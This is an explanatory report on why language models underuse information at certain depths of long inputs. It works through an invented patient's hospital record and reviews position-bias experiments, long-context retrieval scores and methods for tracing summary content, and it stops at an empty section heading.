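# Why language models lose information placed late in long inputs, and how this affects medical summarization

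## How a language model reads a long medical record

Large language models are programs trained on large collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Hospitals and software companies now use them to summarize medical records, many of which are too long for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. But a model does not use every part of a long input equally well. In some experiments, moving a fact to a different place in the input changes whether the model uses it, and a doctor who sees only the summary cannot tell that a fact is missing.

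In an invented example, a 67-year-old man enters the hospital with suspected pneumonia, and his stay produces 60,000 tokens of notes and reports. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of a word.) The admission note lists a penicillin allergy. Halfway through the record, his doctors change the diagnosis to heart failure. Later, they order a chest scan to look for a blood clot. The scan shows an 8-millimeter nodule in the right lung, and the radiologist recommends a repeat scan in six months. The record is in date order, and each fact appears once.

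Depth is a fact's place in the source, from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. The allergy is at depth 0.05, around token 3,000, and the new heart failure diagnosis is at 0.5, around token 30,000. The nodule is at 0.8, around token 48,000. Late information is anything in the last third of the source, so the nodule is late. A model then writes a one-page discharge summary that includes the allergy and the heart failure but leaves out the nodule.

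Doctors call such a nodule incidental because it turns up on a scan for something else. The family doctors in *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* worried about such findings getting lost after a hospital stay. *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules* reports nodules in 10 to 59 percent of patients, depending on the study. Most are harmless, but in the national data of *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, the risk of lung cancer was 3.6 percent one year after the diagnosis of a nodule, and more than 30 percent of patients had no follow-up scan by then.

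### Tokens, attention and position

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues counted words and tokens in hospital records in *Call me Dr Ishmael* (2024), and their medians give about 1.7 tokens per word. At that rate, the man's record is about 36,000 words long. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues tested a hospital tool with room for 8,192 tokens in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, enough to hold the man's record sixteen times.

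Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of layers. The main operation in a layer is attention. For each token, the layer compares that token with the others it may draw on, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the other tokens' content according to those weights. If a record describes an 8-millimeter nodule in the right lung, attention can add information about the size and location to the numbers for "nodule".

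Vaswani and colleagues favored attention partly because it links any two positions in a fixed number of steps, whereas older recurrent networks carried information along one token at a time. They also noted that taking a weighted average over many positions loses some detail, and they ran several attention operations in parallel to offset this.

On that description alone, token 48,000 is as easy to reach as token 3,000. The differences between positions come from other parts of the design. The causal mask limits each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens by setting the weight of every later token to zero. This is necessary because the model learns by predicting the next word, so it must not see that word in advance. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which lets each token keep much of its own content from layer to layer instead of becoming an average of the others.

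A Transformer has "no inherent notion of sequence order" without positional encoding (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026). The original design added a pattern of waves to the numbers that represent each token. Many current models instead rotate those numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that a comparison between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the uneven use of positions to the mask, the residual connections and the positional encoding, which favor different positions and together often favor both ends of the input.

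### Reading in both directions or in one

Transformers come in two main forms, which would read the man's record differently. An encoder-decoder model has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives T5 and BART as examples. The encoder has no causal mask, so when it processes the word "pneumonia" in the admission note, it can draw on the change of diagnosis some 27,000 tokens later. Its representation of that early word can therefore reflect the correction before the decoder starts to write. The decoder then produces the summary token by token, and at each step it can attend to every position in the encoded record.

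A decoder-only model processes the record from left to right and writes the summary as a continuation of the same sequence. It computes the numbers for "pneumonia" before it reaches the correction and never changes them afterward. The model can reconcile the two diagnoses only at tokens from the second half of the record onward. The mask also gives early facts more indirect routes into the summary, because about 57,000 later tokens of the record can draw on the allergy, against 12,000 for the nodule. But every token of the summary comes after the whole record and can attend directly to either fact, so the mask alone cannot hide the nodule.

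Most current large language models are decoder-only. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models, and much less to any weakness in the older design. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Decoder-only models improved significantly when the researchers let them read the input in both directions during fine-tuning, a later round of training on particular tasks. But the inputs were at most 2,048 tokens long, and the tests did not vary where facts appeared, so it remains open whether two-way reading would have kept the model from losing the nodule.

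### What goes into a clinical summary

Whether sixty thousand tokens is a long input depends on the summarizing job. A tool that summarizes a single note usually reads far less. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, the median outpatient note at one academic medical center grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, which is still about a thousand tokens.

Tools that record a visit and draft the note work from a transcript. The 54 real visits in *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (2025) lasted about 25 minutes on average, and their transcripts had a median length of 2,629 words and a maximum of 5,909. Test collections can be much easier to summarize than real visits. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) compares a public set of simulated consultations, in which a transcript of about 1,230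 tokens is reduced to a 490-token note, with real rehabilitation sessions, in which the therapist's note has about one word for every thirteen in the transcript.

The record of a hospital stay is even longer. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, assembled records of nearly 110,000 stays at Columbia University's medical center. The average stay had 18.7 notes and about 11,800 tokens, and the doctor's summary averaged 262 tokens. The standard deviation of record length was more than 21,000 tokens, so the invented record is long but plausible. Adams left out nursing notes and radiology reports, so the full records were longer than these figures.

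In *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025), Landes, Rao and colleagues cite an extreme case, a stay with 1,233 notes, and argue that lengthy admissions overflow even a two-million-token window. That is probably too strong, because the notes in that stay would have to average more than 1,600 tokens each to fill the window, well above the typical outpatient note. Researchers often avoid the problem by keeping inputs short. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) drew on 1.5 million notes from 47,006 admissions but limited inputs to 8,192 tokens, so its results have little relevance to long stays.

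A patient's whole record, covering years of visits, is the largest source. Patterson and colleagues measured what was on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. In 2022 the medians were 359 notes and 98,308 tokens, and the middle half of records ranged from 20,819 to 279,576 tokens. Nearly one record in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Records in other collections are far shorter. Those in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.

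### Where the facts sit

Clinicians who write notes day by day cannot put the main point first, as news reporters do, because on the first day they do not know what it will be. Adams searched the notes for the medical terms in each doctor-written summary. Starting from the oldest note, a reader had to go through 8.5 notes on average, or 80 percent of them, to find every such term. Starting from the newest, it took 7.8 notes, or 73 percent. Within a single note, the terms are slightly more common toward the beginning and again near the end, since notes often open with the patient's history and close with the plan. In a record of twenty notes, this pattern repeats twenty times, so the terms are spread throughout the record.

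This measure counts a fact as relevant only if the doctor put it in the summary, so it would treat the nodule as irrelevant if the doctor left it out. Adams cites work by Kripalani and colleagues in which 33 to 63 percent of discharge summaries lacked diagnostic test results.

The most recent notes come late in the input only if the record is in chronological order. The instructions to the model in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) specify notes in chronological order, but that is a design choice. If the newest note came first, the nodule would move to a depth of about 0.2 and the allergy to about 0.95. Some systems don't order everything by date. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) placed demographic details at the start regardless of their date, and kept only the most recent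 events when a history was too long.

Copying also makes it harder to isolate the effect of depth. Clinicians paste text from one note into the next, and in Adams's data 23 percent of source sentences exactly repeated an earlier one. Terms that the notes mentioned more often were more likely to appear in the doctor's summary. An allergy recorded on the first day can reappear in many later notes, while a nodule found in the last days can reappear in only a few. A model may therefore drop late facts from real records because they occur less often. A "position effect" is a change in how well a model uses a piece of information that is due to depth alone.

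### How the nodule goes missing

A summary may omit a finding because the model never received it. One cause is truncation, which means cutting off the part of an input that does not fit. Kahl and colleagues had ten doctors at UC San Diego Health try a chart-summary tool from Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's record software. One doctor complained that the token limit had restricted the summary to "only 2 notes". Selecting documents by type can also exclude a finding, even without a length limit. The Epic tool drew on discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and clinic notes, so a nodule that appeared only in the radiologist's report would not have reached the model, however large its context window.

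The model may also have received the text about the nodule but failed to use it. One of the San Diego doctors had a patient who was being assessed for a kidney transplant. One of the notes that the tool summarized mentioned the assessment, but the summary left it out.

Alternatively, the model may have used the passage but ranked the nodule below other content. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters noted missing laboratory tests and history, yet they often praised the summaries for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Epic's single fixed instruction for every department contributed to the omissions, because emergency and primary care physicians look for different things. The nodule, for example, matters much more to the family doctor at a later visit than to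 the emergency doctor.

A summary that omits a fact does not show whether the model failed to retrieve it or ranked it too low to include. Asking the model about the fact directly helps distinguish the two. If the model can answer that the scan showed a lung nodule, it was able to retrieve that fact, and the loss more likely happened when it selected what to keep. However, the question makes the fact easier to retrieve than it is during summarization, because it points toward the right passage. To test whether position caused the omission, one has to move the passage about the nodule to the start of the record and run the summary again.

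Whatever the cause, the missing nodule is an omission, meaning a clinically relevant fact that is in the source, here the whole record, but not in the summary. If truncation removed the nodule before the text reached the model, an auditor who compares the summary only with the text the model received will miss the omission. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classes either error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, so a forgotten follow-up scan would qualify. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what a summary says, so the man's summary could be completely faithful and still put him at risk by leaving out the nodule.

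Studies define "omission" and "hallucination" differently, so their error rates may not measure the same thing. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines omission against a reference text instead of the full source, so a fact that the reference also lacks would not count. A taxonomy in the review *Large language models in healthcare* classifies clinically consequential omissions as hallucinations. The raters of the transfer calls marked some plausible inferences as hallucinations, such as a patient's stability inferred from vital signs, because nobody had stated them on the phone.

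### Two competing patterns

Suppose the model received the whole record but lost the nodule because of its position in the text. Researchers have described two patterns of such loss, and which of the man's facts is most likely to be lost depends on the pattern.

The U-shaped "lost in the middle" pattern is named after *Lost in the Middle* (2023). In that paper's tests, models did best when the relevant information was at the very beginning of the input (primacy bias) or the very end (recency bias), and markedly worse when it was in between. If this pattern holds, a model is somewhat more likely to miss the changed diagnosis at 0.5 than the nodule at 0.8.

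In the pattern called "lost in the later", a model uses information steadily less the later it appears in the input. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences on a topic and asked for an account of it. The models drew most on the first quarter of the sentences and least on the last. These inputs were much shorter than a hospital record, so the loss does not require a long input. Shuffling the sentences changed the distribution by only about 5 percent. If this pattern holds for medical summaries, the nodule is the most likely of the three facts to be left out.

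The tasks differed, which may account for part of the disagreement. *Lost in the Middle* tested whether models could find a specific piece of information on request, while Tao and colleagues let the models decide what to mention, which is closer to summarizing. How full the context window is also seems to matter. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the U-shape appeared when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded, and models favored information nearer the end. The man's record fills 6 percent of a one-million-token window and 94 percent of a 64,000-token one, so the nodule's position could make one model more likely to miss it than another.

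## Tests that move one fact through a long input

Most experiments on position effects use simpler material than a hospital record. A researcher inserts a short passage containing one fact into other text and puts a question about the fact at the end. The researcher then varies only the depth of the passage and the amount of surrounding text, and measures the share of questions the model answers correctly at each depth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Greg Kamradt's 2023 "needle in a haystack" test with establishing the method in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, and researchers still call the inserted fact a needle.

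In real records, copying repeats early facts more than late ones, so the effect of depth is hard to isolate. A planted fact appears once, in the same words, wherever it is placed, so if accuracy differs between depths, depth is the likely reason. Tests built from natural documents lack this control because the position of the evidence is fixed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 11 widely used long-input tests and found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

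The design leaves out the hardest part of summarizing, which is deciding what to mention. A high score shows that the model could report the man's nodule if asked, but not that it would mention it unprompted. A low score is more informative, because a fact the model cannot find when asked is unlikely to appear in a summary.

A low score is also easy to misread. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) objects to cutting the middle of a long input just because models use it badly, since they may still use some of it. Cutting the middle of the man's record would certainly remove the heart failure diagnosis, while leaving it in only makes the model less likely to use it.

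### The U-shaped curve of 2023

*Lost in the Middle* used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. The researchers mixed that paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 other Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, which a search program had picked as the most relevant ones that did not contain the answer. Twenty passages came to about 2,900 tokens, roughly the length of a transcript of one clinic visit.

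In two baseline tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly answered 56.1 percent of the questions with no passages, using what it had learned in training, and 88.3 percent with only the passage containing the answer. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for four decoder-only models when that passage was one of twenty.

| Place of the right passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B (16K) |
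|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

When the tenth of 20 passages contained the answer and the other 19 were irrelevant, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no passages at all.

The U-shape was deeper for some models than for others. Claude-1.3's results varied by about four points. LongChat did worst when the fact was in the fifteenth passage and barely recovered at the end, so its curve looks more like a decline than a U.

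Recency bias also helped much less when the answer was late but not last. When the researchers used 30 passages, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window scored 63.7 percent with the answer in the last passage but only 54.9 percent with it in the twenty-fifth, a depth of about 0.8. Its lowest score was 50.5 percent. On this curve, a nodule mentioned at a depth of 0.8 would get only about a third of the advantage that the final position has over the lowest-scoring one.

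The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the U-shape. It remained when they replaced the related passages with random ones, and when they shuffled the passages and told the model they had done so. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate than the other models but also had a U-shape. Among the Llama 2 models, the bias depended on size. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, had only a recency bias, while the versions with 13 billion and 70 billion favored both the beginning and the end of the input.

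In a second task, the input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent at its worst position in the longest list. Its score rose to 100 percent when the researchers put the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it. The causal mask prevents a model from using a request placed after the list while it processes the pairs. The same change did little to improve answers to the Wikipedia questions, so an early request seems to help much more with exact matching than with judging which passage is relevant.

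### Encoder-decoder models under the same test

The researchers ran the Wikipedia questions on two encoder-decoder models to see whether the encoder's lack of a causal mask made a difference. One of them, Flan-UL2, had inputs of up to 2,048 tokens in its last round of training. The ten-passage inputs fit within that length, and its accuracy on them varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. Inputs with twenty or thirty passages exceeded that length, and on those its accuracy followed the U-shape.

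Flan-T5-XXL, which was trained on sequences of 512 tokens, showed a similar pattern, with a larger loss in the middle as the inputs grew. Even the shortest inputs, at ten passages, were probably about three times that length, since ten passages came to about 1,500 tokens or more for the other models in the study. The results therefore show how the loss grows beyond the model's training length, but are little evidence of how it handles shorter inputs.

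*Lost in the Middle* suggests that reading in both directions may have helped Flan-UL2 judge which passage mattered, but the comparison cannot confirm this because the models also differed in size and training data. On the same ten-passage inputs, MPT-30B-Instruct varied by 4.0 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo by 15.6. These two decoder-only models differed far more from each other than the steadier one did from Flan-UL2. The man's record is 29 times as long as Flan-UL2's longest training input, well into the range where the encoder stopped helping.

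### Input length as a share of the window

Later studies did not always find the U-shaped pattern. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) proposes that results differed because the studies filled different shares of the models' context windows. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and measured each input's length as a fraction of the model's window, from 0.06 to 1. They put the relevant text at the start, middle or end of the input.

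The four datasets had 100 items each. The items involved comparing people, working out what kind of room someone is in, applying a rule to two facts, and tracking objects as they move between boxes. Each item came with two yes-or-no questions, one for retrieval and one for reasoning. If the text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the retrieval question could be whether Julie is younger than Julian, which is stated directly. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer.

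The researchers defined three measures from the accuracy at the three positions:

- Primacy intensity = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle
- Recency intensity = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle
- Lost-in-the-middle intensity = the sum of those two differences if both are above zero, and otherwise 0

With twenty passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a primacy intensity of 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points and a recency intensity of 63.2 − 53.8 = 9.4, so its lost-in-the-middle intensity is 31.4. LongChat's primacy and recency intensities are 13.3 and −0.3. Because one of them is negative, its lost-in-the-middle intensity is zero, even though moving the answer away from the start lowered LongChat's score by more than 13 points. A zero on this measure therefore rules out only a U-shaped curve, not other effects of position.

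Averaged over models and datasets, the lost-in-the-middle intensity peaked when inputs filled about a quarter of the context window for reasoning and 38 percent for retrieval, then fell sharply beyond half the window. Accuracy for facts at the end held up, but accuracy for facts at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below. On reasoning questions with a completely full window, Llama-3-70B did best with the relevant text at the end, then in the middle, then at the start. The researchers saw similar trends when they hid one useful Wikipedia page among irrelevant ones.

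These results conflict with the simple claim that models lose late information. If the man's record nearly fills the context window, they suggest that a model is more likely to lose the allergy than the nodule. The evidence for the nodule is indirect, because the tests covered the middle and end of the input but not the point 80% of the way through, where the nodule appears.

The share of the window that the input fills is probably not the whole explanation either. In *Lost in the Middle*, twenty passages filled nearly three-quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window and less than a fifth of the 16,000-token version's, yet the two versions' scores never differed by more than 0.3 points at any position. Both did best by far with the answer at the start. An advertised window may be only a rough guide to the lengths a model saw often in training, and Veseli and colleagues themselves suspect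 that the U-shaped pattern comes from training mostly on short texts.

Some evidence does point to a loss toward the end. Zhang and colleagues cite Buchmann and colleagues (2024), who found that answer quality tended to fall as the evidence came later in documents from six collections of long texts. Those were natural documents, so the later material may also have differed in kind from the earlier material.

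Veseli and colleagues also used their paired questions to separate finding a fact from reasoning with it. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the retrieval question right, but only 38 percent when it got it wrong. When models answered the retrieval question correctly, their reasoning accuracy depended much less on the fact's position, and for some models it was almost constant across positions. In these tests, position mainly affected whether the model found the fact.

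### Whether length alone lowers accuracy

A model can find a fact and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, the two favored positions, and filled the space between with essays. To check retrieval, they had the model copy the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2 percent compared with the short versions.

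The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1 to 66.5 percent on school math problems and from 97 to 47 percent on simple sums of three numbers.

In the masked test, the evidence was still 30,000 positions away from the question, so distance could explain the loss. Du and colleagues tested distance separately by moving the evidence next to the question and putting the blank space in front of both. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral-7B, but in this test the model could attend to the blanks. No single test removed both distance and filler, so the title's "length alone" is slightly stronger than the experiments support, although it is hard to see how blank space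 could do harm except by adding length.

Shortening the input helped, as one would expect if length were causing the errors. With 26,250 tokens of essays added to the input, Mistral's math accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when it first copied out the evidence and then solved the problem from the copy alone.

The larger commercial models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on math problems and none on sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on math. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions, but this is so far from its other results that something other than length may have caused the drop.

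By 2026, the effect had nearly vanished on at least one of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the same collection of school math problems. When the whole problem was at the end of the input, four models released in 2026 solved 96 to 100 percent of the problems with 8,000 tokens of filler and 94 to 100 percent with 64,000. The filler was other math problems with worked solutions, which could have helped the models as examples but was certainly more distracting than blank space.

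On harder tasks, scores still decline at far greater lengths. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of connections between points and tests whether it can trace paths through the network. According to Agentpedia, which draws on the developer's system card, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on one GraphWalks task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. A longer list also contains more connections to search, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of difficulty in these scores.

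### Retrieval in the frontier models of 2026

MRCR v2 is now the standard retrieval test for very long inputs. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* describes it, the input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model must reproduce its reply to a specific one. The hard version has eight requests. A medical equivalent would be a record with eight chest scans and a question about the findings of the sixth.

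Scores on the eight-request version rose steeply within the year. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 76 percent with one million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on inputs between 512,000 tokens and one million. In the same range, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8 percent, according to OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. But Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, did worse than Opus 4.6 at finding several planted items in a long input, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

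These scores are averages over all positions in the input, but a high enough average limits how large a position effect can be. If the requested replies are spread evenly through the input and GPT-6 Astra lost all its points on the longest inputs in the last third, it would still score about 89 percent there. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.6 Sol could score as low as 21 percent. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing challenge, and these scores support that for retrieval on request. The man's 60,000 tokens are far below the lengths at which GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, so it would almost certainly find the nodule if a doctor asked for the result of that scan. However, OpenAI's figures are the best scores across all levels of reasoning effort, and a hospital that runs the model on a cheaper setting might get worse results.

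For many other models, the developers' headline results do not cover position. Zhang and colleagues searched the main result tables for four flagship releases of 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) for seven families of long-input tests, including needle-in-a-haystack, and found none in any table.

### Where position still matters

The effect of position has shrunk most in tests where the model only has to repeat a single planted fact. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested four smaller or cheaper models with facts planted at a range of depths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 were close to perfect at every depth. GPT-5-mini dropped to about 80 percent at the exact midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 still had a clear U-shaped accuracy curve, and when it had to draw an inference from the planted facts, its accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent in the middle.

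Training on long texts seems to account for part of the improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through successive stages of such training and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. On inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high for facts at depths between 0.3 and 0.8, but it fell substantially as training continued. The man's record is within that range of lengths, with the heart failure diagnosis in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.8 range and the nodule at its edge.

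Position still makes a large difference when the surrounding text resembles the target. Zhang and colleagues placed a math problem either in the middle of the input or at the end and varied the filler. When the filler was encyclopedia and news text, three of the five older models had scores that differed by no more than 4 points between the two positions, at every length up to 64,000 tokens. When the filler was solved math problems, one of those three, MiMo-v2-Flash, scored 96 percent with the target at the end and 8 percent with it in the middle, at the longest length. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 100 and 68 percent, and the other three 2026 releases scored nearly the same in both positions.

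Unanswered problems were a harder filler. All four 2026 releases did 16 to 56 points worse, depending on the model and length, when the problem they had to solve was in the middle. When the five older models got a problem in the middle wrong, their answer matched the solution to one of the filler problems 76 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for wrong answers to problems at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy.

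The researchers moved the question along with the facts, so they acknowledge that the model may have failed partly because it could not tell which of many unanswered questions to answer. Each condition also had only 50 problems, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 points. Even so, the difference between fillers is too large to be chance. It matters for medicine because a hospital record is full of near-copies, such as repeated chest scans and daily notes that resemble the ones before. In that respect, a record is more like a page of similar math problems than news text with one fact hidden in it.

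Position effects can also return with less common kinds of text. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed relevant information at the start, middle or end of long stretches of computer code. With Java, a widely used language, the strongest models stayed fairly stable between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With COBOL, an older business language, most models did best when the information was at the end and worst when it was at the start.

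The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model finds a fact. *Not All Needles Are Found* repeated its tests with a prompt that warned the models against making things up, an obvious precaution for a medical tool. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 had been largely consistent. With the warning, GPT-5-mini began to fail systematically on facts at middle-to-late depths once the input filled more than 60 percent of its context window. A nodule mentioned at depth 0.8 in a nearly full window would probably fall within that range.

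## Studies of which parts of a document reach the summary

A model that can find a planted fact on request may still leave it out of a summary. Researchers study what models include by matching each summary to the source sentences it drew on, then plotting how much content came from each part of the document. This is harder than marking an answer right or wrong, because a good summary rewords and merges source sentences. Researchers using different matching methods have reached opposite conclusions about the same model on the same collection of articles.

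### Tracing a summary sentence to its source

The simplest method is to match word pairs between the summary and the source. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) listed the pairs of neighboring words in each summary, found every place those pairs occur in the source, and counted the matches in each of 20 equal slices of the source.

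This method fails when a summary paraphrases the record. Suppose a better summary of the invented record said, "The patient needs follow-up imaging for a small pulmonary lesion." That sentence has no word pair in common with the radiologist's note, "8 mm nodule, right lung. Repeat scan in six months." But it shares "the patient" and "patient needs" with "The patient needs oxygen" in the admission note. Word matching would therefore trace the statement to a depth of about 0.05 instead of 0.8, and a late fact that the model used would count as evidence that the model favors the beginning.

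Ravaut and colleagues also aligned whole sentences. They added source sentences to a set one at a time, as long as each addition increased the word overlap between the set and the summary. Chance matches on common phrases affect this method less, but it still depends on shared words.

Entailment avoids that dependence by testing whether one sentence follows from another. Tao and colleagues split the source and the model's answer into sentences with one fact each, then used a smaller language model to test which answer sentences the source supported. They checked the method on constructed answers in which two-thirds of the sentences came from the source, and it measured 66.9 percent. However, the other sentences were about unrelated topics, which makes them much easier to rule out than similar sentences about the same patient.

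In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) scored every pair of summary and source sentences with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and rates how close they are in meaning. Reading them together allows attention to connect phrases such as "repeat scan" and "follow-up imaging." For each summary sentence, the researchers ranked the source sentences by score, found the largest drop between neighboring scores, and kept the sentences above that drop that also scored well above average.

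Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, hired annotators to mark the sentences in news articles that contributed to each summary. Rahimi and colleagues used those marks to test the methods. On XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries, the annotators had marked 78 percent of the sentences that the cross-encoder picked and 50 percent of those that word pairs picked. The figure was 69 percent for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that synonyms can match. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries reuse more of the article's wording, the figures were 78 percent for the cross-encoder, 59 percent for word pairs and 72 percent for BERTScore.

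These percentages do not count the source sentences that a method misses. In one of Rahimi and colleagues' examples, a summary reports that prominent Liberal Democrats lost three Scottish strongholds. The annotators marked two source sentences for it. The cross-encoder found one of them, and word pairs found neither. The annotated articles also averaged only 10 to 12 sentences. A hospital record can have thousands of sentences, many of them near-copies, and the cross-encoder may do considerably worse there.

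Suhara and Alikaniotis found that the summarizing model's attention weights were worse at identifying a summary's source sentences than every other method they compared. On XSum, the best method was to remove one source sentence at a time and measure how much less probable the same summary became.

### Where summaries draw their content

Ravaut and colleagues studied six models: the encoder-decoder model Flan-UL2 and five decoder-only models, including Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. They used ten collections of documents, from chats and news to government reports and medical research articles from PubMed. By the word-pair method, the models took much more of their content from the first fifth of the source than human summarizers did. The researchers then matched summary sentences to source sentences, using only the text that fit in each model's context window, and found that the first and last tenths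 of that text were heavily overrepresented. On PubMed, all the models they tested showed a clear U-shaped pattern, drawing more from the beginning and end than from the middle.

Rahimi and colleagues used the cross-encoder to study summaries by GPT-3.5 and four small open models, and found nearly the reverse in short documents. Human summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles drew on content at an average depth of 0.32, compared with 0.36 to 0.42 for the models. The models also drew on later content than people did in XSum and in SAMSum, a collection of chats. Both people and models favored the beginning, but the models took 7 to 12 percent less from it than people did and 5 to 9 percent more from the middle and later parts.

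The findings conflict most on XSum. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) defines position bias as a departure from where human summaries draw their content, so a model that summarizes the opening of a news story is unbiased if people do the same. Large language models mostly had little bias on three of the paper's four collections. On XSum, though, they strongly favored the beginning, while the human summaries seemed to draw evenly on the whole article. GPT-3.5 was one of those models, but Rahimi and colleagues found that it drew on later XSum content than people did.

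Much of this disagreement is about the human summaries. Chhabra and colleagues matched sentences by their words and found the human content spread evenly over the article. The cross-encoder put that content's average depth at 0.31, and its results closely followed the annotators' marks. But XSum is poorly suited to settling the question, because each "human summary" is the article's introductory sentence, which the makers of the collection separated from the rest. Suhara and Alikaniotis's annotators judged that 52 percent of these sentences could not have been written from the remaining text, so those sentences have no true source in it.

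On the annotated articles, tracing by word pairs underestimated how much of the summary came from the beginning and overestimated how much came from the end. If the method makes the same errors on models' summaries, more accurate tracing would weaken the evidence that models favor the end, but not the evidence that they favor the beginning.

### Late content and the quality of a summary

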